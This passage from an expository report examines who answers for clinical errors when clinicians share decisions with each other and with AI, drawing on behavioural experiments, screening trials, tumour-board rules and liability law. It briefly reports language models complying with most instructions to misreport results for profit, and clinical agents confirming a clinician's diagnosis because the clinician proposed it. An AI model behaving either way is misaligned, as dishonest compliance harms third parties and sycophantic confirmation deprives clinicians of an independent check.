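Someone who decides alone is certain to be pivotal (p = 1), so they take the money only if the deaths are no worse to them than losing €10 (c ≤ 1). If p is 0.25, even someone for whom the deaths are three times as bad as losing €10 will take the money. Participants did take the money more often when they thought they were less likely to be pivotal. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% would have refused regardless of p.

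Participants might have lowered their estimates of the probability p to excuse a choice they had already made. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 87 observers with nothing at stake estimated p. The observers' estimates were similar to the participants'.

That experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among participants who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations. When the groups played again after learning that their donation was lost, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

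Falk and colleagues also had groups decide one member at a time, with each member knowing the earlier choices. The first to decide kept the money 43.3% of the time, about as often as people who decided alone. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after them kept the money too. In the second round, after people had seen the group fail, the share of first deciders who kept the money rose to 76.7%.

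A radiologist can save time by hurrying, but gains no money by missing a bleed. Suppose the hospital still stops the clot-dissolving drug if either the radiologist or the model flags a bleed. A careful radiologist finds 90% of small bleeds and a hurried one finds 80%, and the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the model's.

| Small bleeds missed per 100 | Careful radiologist | Hurried radiologist |
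|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 20 |
| With a model that finds 90% | 1 | 2 |
| With a model that finds 40% | 6 | 12 |

Without a model, a radiologist who hurries misses ten more bleeds in every hundred than one who takes care. With the better model, hurrying adds only one missed bleed, so the radiologist has much less reason to take care. Hurrying may not matter here, since a hurried radiologist with that model still misses far fewer bleeds than a careful one without it. But with a model that finds only 40% of the bleeds, the hurried radiologist misses 12, more than a careful one working alone. A model with an excellent overall record could still find only 40% of very small, deep bleeds, and a radiologist who knew only the overall record would hurry on those cases too, where hurrying leads to more missed bleeds.

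The experiments make this plausible but don't establish it. Participants who refused the money usually achieved nothing, because somebody else took it, whereas a radiologist who finds the bleed prevents the harm, even if the model would have found it anyway. Falk and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the bystander experiments, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, although anyone who did help would succeed.

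### Handing the choice to another person

Delegating a choice can protect a person more than sharing it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone 5 points or take the unfair option, which gave the first and second players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

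In the main version, with 144 participants, most of the punishment went to whoever had made the final choice. In another version, with 132 participants, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die that chose the unfair option 40% of the time.

| How the unfair division came about | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
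| First player delegated and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it, with a die available | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| First player delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person removed about 69% of the first player's punishment, and delegating to the die removed about 36%. First players saw this advantage, and 56% of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice on average. When other students played the game ten times, punishment followed the same pattern, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

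Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with their own measure, which assigns responsibility according to how much each person raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose observers first think an unfair division is 30% likely, delegation raises this to 40%, and the second player's choice makes it certain. The first player caused 10 of the 70 percentage points of increase and so has a seventh of the responsibility. The measure predicted punishment better than explanations based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. But it assigns no responsibility to chance, so it can't explain why people who delegated to the die were punished less than people who chose unfairly themselves.

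Later experiments extended the result and found a limit. In Oexl (2013), *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, blame shifted even to a delegate who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, which closely resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. But in *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott found that when decision makers kept the choice but had a spokesperson announce an unfair division, recipients punished both of them more. They attribute this to the way spokespeople delivered the message.

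These games measure how students divide punishment for deliberate unfairness over small sums. A hospital manager may let the on-call radiologist decide when to overrule the AI system because of the radiologist's expertise. Delegating the decision may also let the manager escape blame, and an investigator can't tell from the delegation alone whether that was the motive.

### When the partner is a machine

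A computer can't feel regret or share the punishment, so we might expect people to feel fully responsible for a choice they share with one. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested this with 399 participants in Jena. A person deciding alone could give themselves and a recipient 5 units each, or take 6 and leave the recipient 1. In two other versions, the person shared the decision with either a second person or a computer, and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions.

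Participants rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person gave ratings 14 points lower than those who decided alone (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Sharing it with a computer had about the same effect, with ratings another 2 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Feelings of guilt didn't differ reliably between any of the versions.

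In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, people chose selfishly least often when alone, more often with a computer, and most often with a human partner, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The lack of a significant effect with human partners was surprising because in an earlier experiment they cite, 65% chose selfishly when two people decided, compared with 26% alone. With about 60 active decision makers in each version, Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

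The reporting also calls for some caution, because the abstract of a conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), describes a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the abstract of the journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), describes none. The computer was also unusually easy to understand. Kirchkamp and Strobel left complex machines whose choices people can't predict for later research, and that case matters most for a head scan.

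How people instruct a machine can make a much larger difference. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants roll a die ten times in private and report the results, earning one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and produced very similar results.

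| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Told the machine exactly what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more readily when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out how. Another possible explanation is that the dial people used to instruct the machine had five settings between the two extremes, which may have tempted them to compromise. The researchers also asked about moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the experiments show that people behaved differently but don't confirm that they felt less responsible.

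In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. They didn't ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than the human. When Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task, people intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. Developers have since replaced the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

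Another experiment, the NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, let people involve ChatGPT in dividing $10 with a stranger. About 35% did, even though it took much longer. They gave the stranger significantly less than people who didn't involve it. Since participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, the less generous ones may simply have been more likely to do so.

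Sharing a decision with a machine probably makes people feel less responsible by about as much as sharing it with another person does, but only one small experiment compares the two directly. There is stronger evidence that vague instructions make dishonesty easier. Hospital managers give this kind of instruction when they ask a supplier to set a deferral threshold that "keeps the queue short". They might hesitate to write "miss two more bleeds a year", although the threshold could have that effect. Nobody has tested whether managers would choose differently if they had to write the second version, but requiring them to do so would take a hospital little effort.

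### What makes people careful again

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999, and Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most ways of holding people accountable don't improve their judgement. People think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. This also requires that they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

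The audience's views matter because a person who knows them can satisfy the audience by agreeing with it. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, similarly found that accountability in a simulated meeting sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

What people have to answer for also matters. Outcome accountability means they answer for whether they were right, and process accountability means they answer for how they reached their judgement. When errors are rare, outcomes are a poor guide to how careful someone was. Fewer than one in ten of the suspected stroke patients in Geneva had a bleed, so a radiologist who signed "no bleed" every time without looking would have been right about 91% of the time. A reviewer who asked how the radiologist had examined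 the images would discover the problem much sooner.

Process accountability also has limits. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that experimental psychologists have emphasised its benefits, and they point out blind spots in that research. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that it improved judgement in relatively simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to complex ones in which information has to be interpreted together. Reading a scan is probably closer to the complex kind, since a bright spot can mean a bleed in one place and a harmless calcium deposit in another. Having to explain a reading may therefore ensure that radiologists look at the whole scan without making them better at recognising what they see.

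These findings add to the case against requiring radiologists who work with a model to give a reason only when they override it, because they can infer from such a rule what the reviewer would prefer before they read the scan. The hospital could instead ask radiologists to explain a random sample of reports, including some that agree with the model, chosen before anyone knows which were wrong. The reviewer shouldn't reveal a view of the scan until the radiologist has explained theirs.

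In a committee, the hospital could check each member's first reading against the correct diagnosis, even when the committee was right. A member who missed a bleed that two colleagues found would still have to explain the miss. This gives everyone a reason to read carefully, even if their vote is unlikely to change the decision. The hospital could also tell readers which bleeds the model tends to miss, because those are the cases where their care matters most.

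These are inferences from games with students and online volunteers, and from a simulated meeting of advertising staff. None of the experiments measured how carefully clinicians read scans when they shared the work. The proposed reviews would also take time from other patients, and a hospital should not try to remove all the protection that sharing gives. In the lottery experiment, people who had a bad result alone made a worse choice in the next round, and a radiologist who has just learned of a missed bleed may have another stroke scan to read.

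## Who answers for a decision in a clinical team

A review of a scan reading is useful only if the right person has to attend, and medicine has long had rules about who that is. After the missed bleed, the hospital can hold an inquiry and a medical regulator can investigate the doctors. If the man had died, a coroner might have held an inquest. These bodies ask each person about their own duties, so the radiologist, the stroke physician and the hospital's managers would face different questions about the same error.

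### Duties around one scan

The stroke physician, as the treating clinician, is responsible for the patient's care as a whole. That includes telling the radiologist when the symptoms began, reading the report, checking it against the patient's condition and explaining the treatment. If the patient is vomiting and losing consciousness, the physician should question a report of "no bleed", whether it came from a person, a model or both.

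The radiologist is responsible for interpreting the scan and for getting an urgent finding to someone who can act on it. A radiologist who sees a bleed at two in the morning and files the report without phoning anyone has neglected the second duty, even though the prediction was correct. Guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists makes the doctor who requested the scan responsible for reading the report and acting on it.

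If a resident reads the scan first, a supervisor has to judge whether the resident is ready to read alone and can get help. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds doctors who delegate care accountable for that decision and for the steps taken to keep the patient safe, but not for everything the other person then does. The same division would suit a model that reads scans alone. Whoever let it read alone answers for that choice, and this is usually the hospital rather than the radiologist on call.

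The hospital also has to provide the staff, the equipment and a way of noticing when something has not been done. *Legal medicine implications of a multidisciplinary approach to managing Traumatic Encephalopathy Syndrome* describes an Australian case about this last duty. A young man went to a clinic with crushing chest pain, and a GP referred him to a cardiologist, but he missed the appointment. He visited the clinic several more times, but nobody pursued the problem, and some months later he died of a heart attack. The clinic's system for following up serious cases had failed. The court found the physician in charge of the clinic negligent, but not the GP, because following up missed appointments was that physician's job.

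### What a handover moves

When the evening radiologist goes home without reading a scan, the night radiologist becomes responsible for reading it. The evening radiologist still has to tell the night radiologist if the scan is urgent, and still answers for any report they have already signed. Results that arrive after a change of shift are easy to miss, because each doctor may think the other will check them.

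Better handovers seem to prevent harm. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after residents learned a standard way to hand patients over. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

When a clinician asks a colleague for advice, the colleague becomes responsible too, and the clinician remains so. In *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams*, Gardner and Wang describe a 1980 case from New South Wales in which an orthopaedic surgeon asked a neurosurgeon for a second opinion on a spinal treatment already under way. The neurosurgeon decided to see the patient later, and by then she was paraplegic. The court held that the neurosurgeon had owed her a duty of care even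 though he had never seen her, because the danger to her depended partly on his advice.

Gardner and Wang also describe a recent American decision about informal advice, where the doctor has not examined the patient or opened the records. The court held that a duty can arise if the doctor could foresee that somebody would rely on the advice. If a physician stops a radiologist in a corridor and asks them to glance at a scan, the radiologist may therefore be responsible for the reply.

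### The tumour board

A tumour board is a regular meeting where specialists discuss patients with cancer and recommend a treatment for each. It usually includes surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, and often specialist nurses. It is the main committee in medicine that considers individual patients, so its rules are the best guide to what might happen if a committee read the man's scan.

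In *Multidisciplinary care in oncology* (2006), Sidhom and Poulsen, two Australian radiation oncologists, argued that each doctor on a multidisciplinary board answers personally for its decisions, because the law assigns responsibility to individuals and a board has no legal identity of its own. Studdert (2008), in *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?*, highlights their point that a board is not a strict democracy in which the majority rules. A radiologist who thinks the others have misunderstood a scan therefore can't treat the matter as settled because they were outvoted.

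*Medicolegal Considerations in Multidisciplinary Cancer Care* (Karas, Rankin and Stone, 2020) reviews an Australian survey of 18 boards in which only 48% of doctors realised that they were individually liable for the board's decisions. Some 85% had at some time disagreed with a final decision, and 71% had not formally dissented when they disagreed.

An Australian workshop of clinicians, lawyers and ethicists turned the argument into practical advice in a report that Sidhom co-wrote. Evans, Zorbas and colleagues (2008) explain in *Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care* that everyone who contributes to a recommendation shares responsibility for it within their own field. The radiologist answers for the reading of the scan but not for the dose of chemotherapy. The treating clinician must make sure the board has complete and accurate information, and afterwards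 discusses the recommendation with the patient. Nobody should begin the treatment unless the patient agrees.

The workshop also wanted boards to record each contributor's name and discipline, the recommended plan and any dissent. French law already requires the patient's file to include the plan and the participants' names and qualifications. Karas and colleagues cite two audits that show uneven practice elsewhere. In an audit of 51 Australian boards, a quarter of the recommended plans never reached the patient's record. In an audit at a British hospital, 97.1% of discussions had clear and accurate notes. Staff there checked the electronic record after each meeting and followed up with anyone who had failed to fill it in.

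### Silent and absent members

Evans and colleagues exempt people who attend only to observe, such as medical students, from responsibility for the recommendation. Responsibility is harder to assign when a specialist attends as a member but says nothing. Some writers treat silence as agreement, and Gardner and Wang warn that unless a member's dissent or abstention is recorded, one could argue that everyone present supported the plan.

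This is a reasonable rule for a member whose expertise was relevant. The board relied on the radiologist to point out a misread scan, and the patient could not have known that one member had doubts. The rule would be unfair for a question outside the member's field, for which Gardner and Wang recommend a recorded abstention.

A team member who contributed to a mistake is still responsible for that contribution after recording a dissent from the decision. A radiologist who misreported the size of a tumour, and then opposed surgery because of the patient's age, still has to answer for the measurement. Karas and colleagues say that recording a dissent removes responsibility for the decision, which is too generous in cases like this.

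A member who missed the meeting gave no advice to answer for, but somebody has to explain why the board went ahead without them. Absence is common. *Investigating the efficiency of lung multi‐disciplinary team meetings* reports that only 20 of 96 observed meetings, held by eight lung cancer teams, had the required members. In 36 meetings, at least one core member who should have stayed throughout attended only in part. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer* points out that a missing core member weakens the protection a group decision gives, because the board lacks that person's expertise. A board without a radiologist should postpone any recommendation that depends on a disputed scan, or get a radiologist's opinion first. If the hospital has too few radiologists for the board to do either, the hospital has to answer for that.

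A few people may make the decision even when the whole team meets. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* describes a colorectal team in which several disciplines took part in the discussion but only surgeons made the decision. A record that listed everyone present as an equal contributor would misrepresent such a meeting.

### When the treatment differs from the recommendation

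Tumor boards often change what doctors had planned. In *Changes in surgical management resulting from case review at a breast cancer multidisciplinary tumor board*, Newman, Guest and colleagues (2006) followed 149 patients who came to an American cancer centre with a diagnosis and a plan from elsewhere. The board's specialists reinterpreted the images of 45% of them and the pathology of 29%, and the board changed the recommended surgery for 52%. The patients were seeking a second opinion, so these percentages are probably higher than for cancer patients in general. The figures don't show how often the board was right.

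Clinicians mostly follow the team's recommendation. Blazeby, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of clinical decision-making in multi-disciplinary cancer teams*, compared 273 decisions by a British team with the treatment patients received. The treatment differed from the decision in 41 cases (15%). The reason was the patient's other illnesses in 18 cases, the patient's choice in 14 and new clinical information in eight. In one case the reason was unclear.

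Most of these departures were therefore justified, though many of the patients' illnesses and wishes might have come up at the meeting if someone who knew them had been there. A hospital that treated every departure as a failure would push clinicians to operate on patients who were too frail for surgery or didn't want it. French law requires the treating physician to write down the reason for departing from the plan. Karas and colleagues report that physicians in Germany must be able to justify a departure and must also review the recommendation critically before they carry it out. The German rule would suit AI advice too, because it makes physicians answerable for following a recommendation as well as for overriding it.

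The patient may hear little of the board's disagreement. In *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016) observed 35 meetings and 37 clinics at three English head and neck cancer centres. Members recognised that the clinician presenting the options might frame them to favour his or her own preference. Evans and colleagues recommend telling the patient about dissenting views, which at least gives the patient a reason to ask questions.

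### Two readers and an arbitrator

In most European breast screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they agree, their decision usually stands. If they disagree, the scan goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides.

If two readers each wrongly flag 4% of healthy women, and their errors are independent, recalling every woman flagged by either reader would alarm nearly 8% of healthy women. An arbitrator can dismiss many of these false alarms, but may also dismiss a cancer that one reader found. If that happens, an inquiry should question the arbitrator about dismissing it and the other reader about missing it. The reader who found the cancer has nothing to answer for, provided the programme recorded the first readings.

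Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and most women screened have no cancer. Three large studies have tested whether AI can take over part of the work.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the double-reading group, or 29% more per woman screened. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

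Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some would never have harmed the woman. A useful check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. The trial showed that AI was not appreciably worse, which is what it was designed to test. The 12% reduction could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase).

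PRAIM followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI could not reduce the number of radiologists reading a scan. It tagged 57% of scans in the AI group as normal, and if a radiologist judged a scan clear that the program had rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI and recalled women at about the same rate. They spent about 43% less time on the scans tagged normal. But radiologists chose when to use the program, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, even though the researchers adjusted for this. The 2025 results did not include interval cancers.

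The ScreenTrustCAD study, at a Stockholm hospital, came closest to making AI a second reader. Two radiologists and an AI program read the scans of each of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Radiologists then discussed every scan that any of the three had flagged. One radiologist and the program would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

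| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Women assigned at random | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Same scans, different pairs of readers |
| What the AI did | Chose between one reader and two | Tagged normal scans and issued warnings | Acted as an extra reader |
| Cancers per 1,000 women with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
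| Who signed a negative result | One radiologist, or two for the highest-risk scans | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |

A radiologist signed every result in all three studies, so none of them tested a model reporting alone. But MASAI changed who answers for a missed cancer. Under double reading, a woman whose cancer was missed can question both radiologists who read her scan. If the program gave her scan a low score, she can question only one, who can fairly point out that a colleague would once have read it too. Whoever chose to reserve double reading for scans with the top score has to explain why no second radiologist read hers. They have a strong explanation, since women in the trial's AI group did at least as well on average.

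### A second opinion when the model disagrees

Having two physicians read every head scan at night would be expensive. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a cheaper "rule of disagreement". The physician in charge gets a second opinion from an AI, goes ahead if it matches their own, and asks another human if it doesn't. Kempt and Nagel want to use AI as widely as possible while keeping it clear who is responsible.

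In the invented example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the model disagreed on about 126, so the rule would require about 126 extra readings instead of the 1,000 for full double reading. If the second radiologist settled two thirds of the disagreements correctly, errors would fall from the 81 that a radiologist makes alone to 58. That is one error avoided for every five or six extra readings, which many hospitals would think worthwhile.

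The rule does not help with scans such as the man's, on which the radiologist and the model make the same mistake, and neither does the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated. Like requiring written reasons for overrides, the rule also discourages disagreement, because a radiologist who disagrees with the model at night has to wake a colleague. The rule would therefore work best if the radiologist entered a finding before seeing the model's output.

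It is also unclear who answers for the mistake if the second radiologist sides with the model and both are wrong. A sensible solution, found in the rules for tumour boards, is that the second radiologist answers for the opinion and the first for deciding whether to accept it. The report should record that the two radiologists disagreed. For a stroke patient, the hospital also needs a time limit for the second opinion. If no colleague responds in time, the physician should at least know that the reading is in dispute before ordering treatment.

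### Checking a tool before and after it goes live

None of these people can easily tell from a single scan that a program performs badly at their hospital. Finding out requires comparing its output with the truth over many patients, and only the hospital has the records and authority to do that. The hospital is therefore responsible for validating the program before clinicians rely on it, monitoring it in use, and withdrawing it if it fails.

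The best-known failure is that of a model that the American company Epic supplied with its electronic health records. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It scored 0.63 for how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

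Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those flags were correct. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert could most obviously have helped.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) again used Michigan data in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A hospital's own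 validation can therefore mislead it unless it tests the model on the information available when a prediction would be useful.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, as Ross (2022) reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current version, but they do show why a hospital can't fulfill its duty just by reading the developer's marketing material.

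Validating a program for rare errors takes many cases. If the head-scan program finds all ten small, deep bleeds in a hospital's test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 30 such bleeds and no misses, the limit is about 10%. One hospital could need years to collect 30, so several would do better to pool their scans.

Monitoring is also difficult because misses are rare. In Geneva the program missed a bleed in about one of every 190 patients with a suspected stroke. A monthly random sample of 200 scans would contain about one such miss, so the hospital could easily fail to notice if the rate doubled. It should also examine every case in which a radiologist overruled the program or a bleed was found later. Somebody needs the authority to switch the program off. The hospital should decide in advance what would justify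 doing so, because a department that has spent months building its work around a program will be tempted to explain away the first bad results.

Hospitals don't always make someone responsible for choosing, validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls unclear or neglected responsibility for these tasks an "accountability vacuum" and includes the Epic model among the documented cases. Laws can still apply when there is such a vacuum. Agyei proposes a framework that sets out who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and how the hospital will investigate incidents and inform patients. The American Medical Association (AMA) has a more practical eight-step toolkit that begins with making an executive accountable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

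### Agents that act

The program in the example only returns "bleed" or "no bleed". An AI agent could also order the scan, search the patient's notes, draft the report and page the physician, all of which clinicians used to do and answer for.

In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker. In October it published a framework under which agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The two positions are compatible if an agent can earn authority over limited steps, such as ordering a scan, while a physician keeps the final decision. An essay in *JAMA* goes further. It suggests that AI might be ready to outperform physicians at tasks including diagnosis and recommending treatment, and that physicians might eventually hold it back (Medical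 Economics, 2026, *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*).

If so, the choice of where to keep a human matters more than the signature. Under a framework that the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society, physicians' work includes helping to define where human oversight remains essential. Radiologists would then have a say in settings such as the deferral threshold, which developers and managers might otherwise choose without them. They would also have to answer for agreeing to a bad setting.

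American medical bodies disagree about how much responsibility physicians should bear. In a November 2026 brief, the AMA gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. It argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the system is beyond their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, had earlier issued principles that put the responsibility on the physician. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected to these principles in an interview with Law360, and Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that their emphasis on physicians surprised him.

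The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in sharing their responsibility with others. Its position is still the better one, because it follows the rule that already governs tumour boards, where people answer for their own part of the decision. A radiologist can't answer for validation data that only the developer has seen. But the AMA's division works only if the developer and the hospital have to explain themselves to somebody, and a medical board has power over doctors, not software companies.

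A physician also has to know what an agent may do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 guide to clinical agents, counts any agent action that surprises the supervising clinician as a safety event, even if the action was correct, because clinicians can't reliably supervise an agent if they don't know what it can do. If the agent cancels a repeat scan and the stroke physician learns of it an hour later, the hospital should investigate even if the patient wasn't harmed.

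The guide also warns that an agent asked to verify a clinician's tentative diagnosis may confirm it because the clinician proposed it. Such an agent would defeat the rule of disagreement, since the radiologist would almost never have to call a colleague. A hospital that uses an agent to check readings should therefore withhold the radiologist's finding from the agent until it has recorded its own.

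## Who is legally liable for a clinical prediction

A hospital inquiry can establish why nobody reported the 68-year-old man's bleed, but he needs a legal claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the developer to get money for his care. He would have to prove something different about each of them, and he could lose all three claims even though the bleed is visible on the scan.

### Negligence by the clinician

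To win a negligence claim, the man has to show that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and harmed him as a result. The duty is rarely in dispute, because radiologists owe a duty of care to the patients whose scans they read.

The standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances. A radiologist who misses a bleed hasn't necessarily fallen below it. In England a doctor is usually not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their view is logically defensible. American courts have traditionally asked what other doctors customarily do. The first readers in Stockholm missed about one bleed in seven without AI, so the radiologist's expert witness could argue that competent readers often miss a bleed of five millimetres. The man's expert already knows where the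 bleed is, so will find it easy to see. It would be fairer to mix the scan with others and show it to several radiologists who know nothing about the case.

The AI output alone is a weak defence for the radiologist, whose job was to read the images. It is weaker still if the developer sells the program only for triage, as with the Geneva program, because the absence of a flag was never meant to be a finding. The output might help a radiologist who studied the faint spot, was unsure about it, and knew that the program had a good record on small bleeds. The stroke physician has a stronger defence, because a physician can normally rely on a radiologist's report unless the patient's condition contradicts it.

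Proving harm is difficult too. The bleed had weakened the man's arm and slurred his speech before he reached the hospital, so he would probably have had some disability even after a correct report. He can claim only for the extra harm the drug caused. Most courts also require him to show that the drug more likely than not made him worse. If the chance that it did is 40%, he will usually get nothing, although he would get 40% of his loss under the method Chockler and Halpern applied to the farmer's insecticide.

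### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

The AI can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can follow or reject its output. In two of these four combinations, the patient normally has nothing to sue for.

| | Radiologist follows the output | Radiologist rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | The report is correct, so there is no claim | The program flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses it. The radiologist may be liable, and the flag is evidence that a warning was available |
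| AI is wrong | Both miss the bleed. The radiologist may be liable if a reasonable reader would have seen it, and the developer if the program was defective | The report is correct, so there is no claim unless the extra checking caused a harmful delay |

A court can give more weight to standard practice than to whether the AI was right, so a physician is legally safer rejecting unusual advice, however accurate the model is. Suppose a model recommends against the clot-dissolving drug for a patient who should receive it under the guideline. A physician who withholds the drug departs from standard care and may be liable if the advice was wrong. If the physician gives the drug and the advice was right, the patient is harmed, but a claim will probably fail because most doctors would have given the same treatment.

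Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues addressed this in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They concluded that liability makes it safest for doctors to use AI to confirm what they already intend to do, which limits its value. A model can improve care only when its advice differs from what the doctor would have done.

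This could change if the standard of care comes to include AI, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests it may. A radiologist who read a difficult scan without an available AI program might then have to explain why. Following common practice has never been a complete defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their boats had no working radios to receive a storm warning, although few tugs carried radios at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device.

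### The hospital's two kinds of liability

If the radiologist was negligent, the man can normally sue the hospital too, as the radiologist's employer. But many American radiologists work for separate companies, so a hospital may argue that it doesn't employ them. Courts sometimes reject this argument if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist worked for the hospital.

A hospital can also be liable for its own choices, even if every clinician was careful. It may have bought the program without testing it, left it running after staff complained, or given radiologists only seconds to review each negative scan. If a deferring system kept the man's scan, no clinician read it, so his most obvious claim is against the hospital for choosing that system. He would have to show what a reasonable hospital would have done, which is hard while hospitals differ so much in how they validate AI. But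 the tugboat case suggests that a hospital may not be excused just because other hospitals don't check either.

### The developer and the learned intermediary

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect affects particular items and is unlikely here because every hospital runs the same copy of the program. To prove a design defect, the man would usually have to show that a feasible alternative, such as a program trained on more small bleeds, would have detected his bleed. A warning defect means the developer failed to disclose a danger it knew or should have known about.

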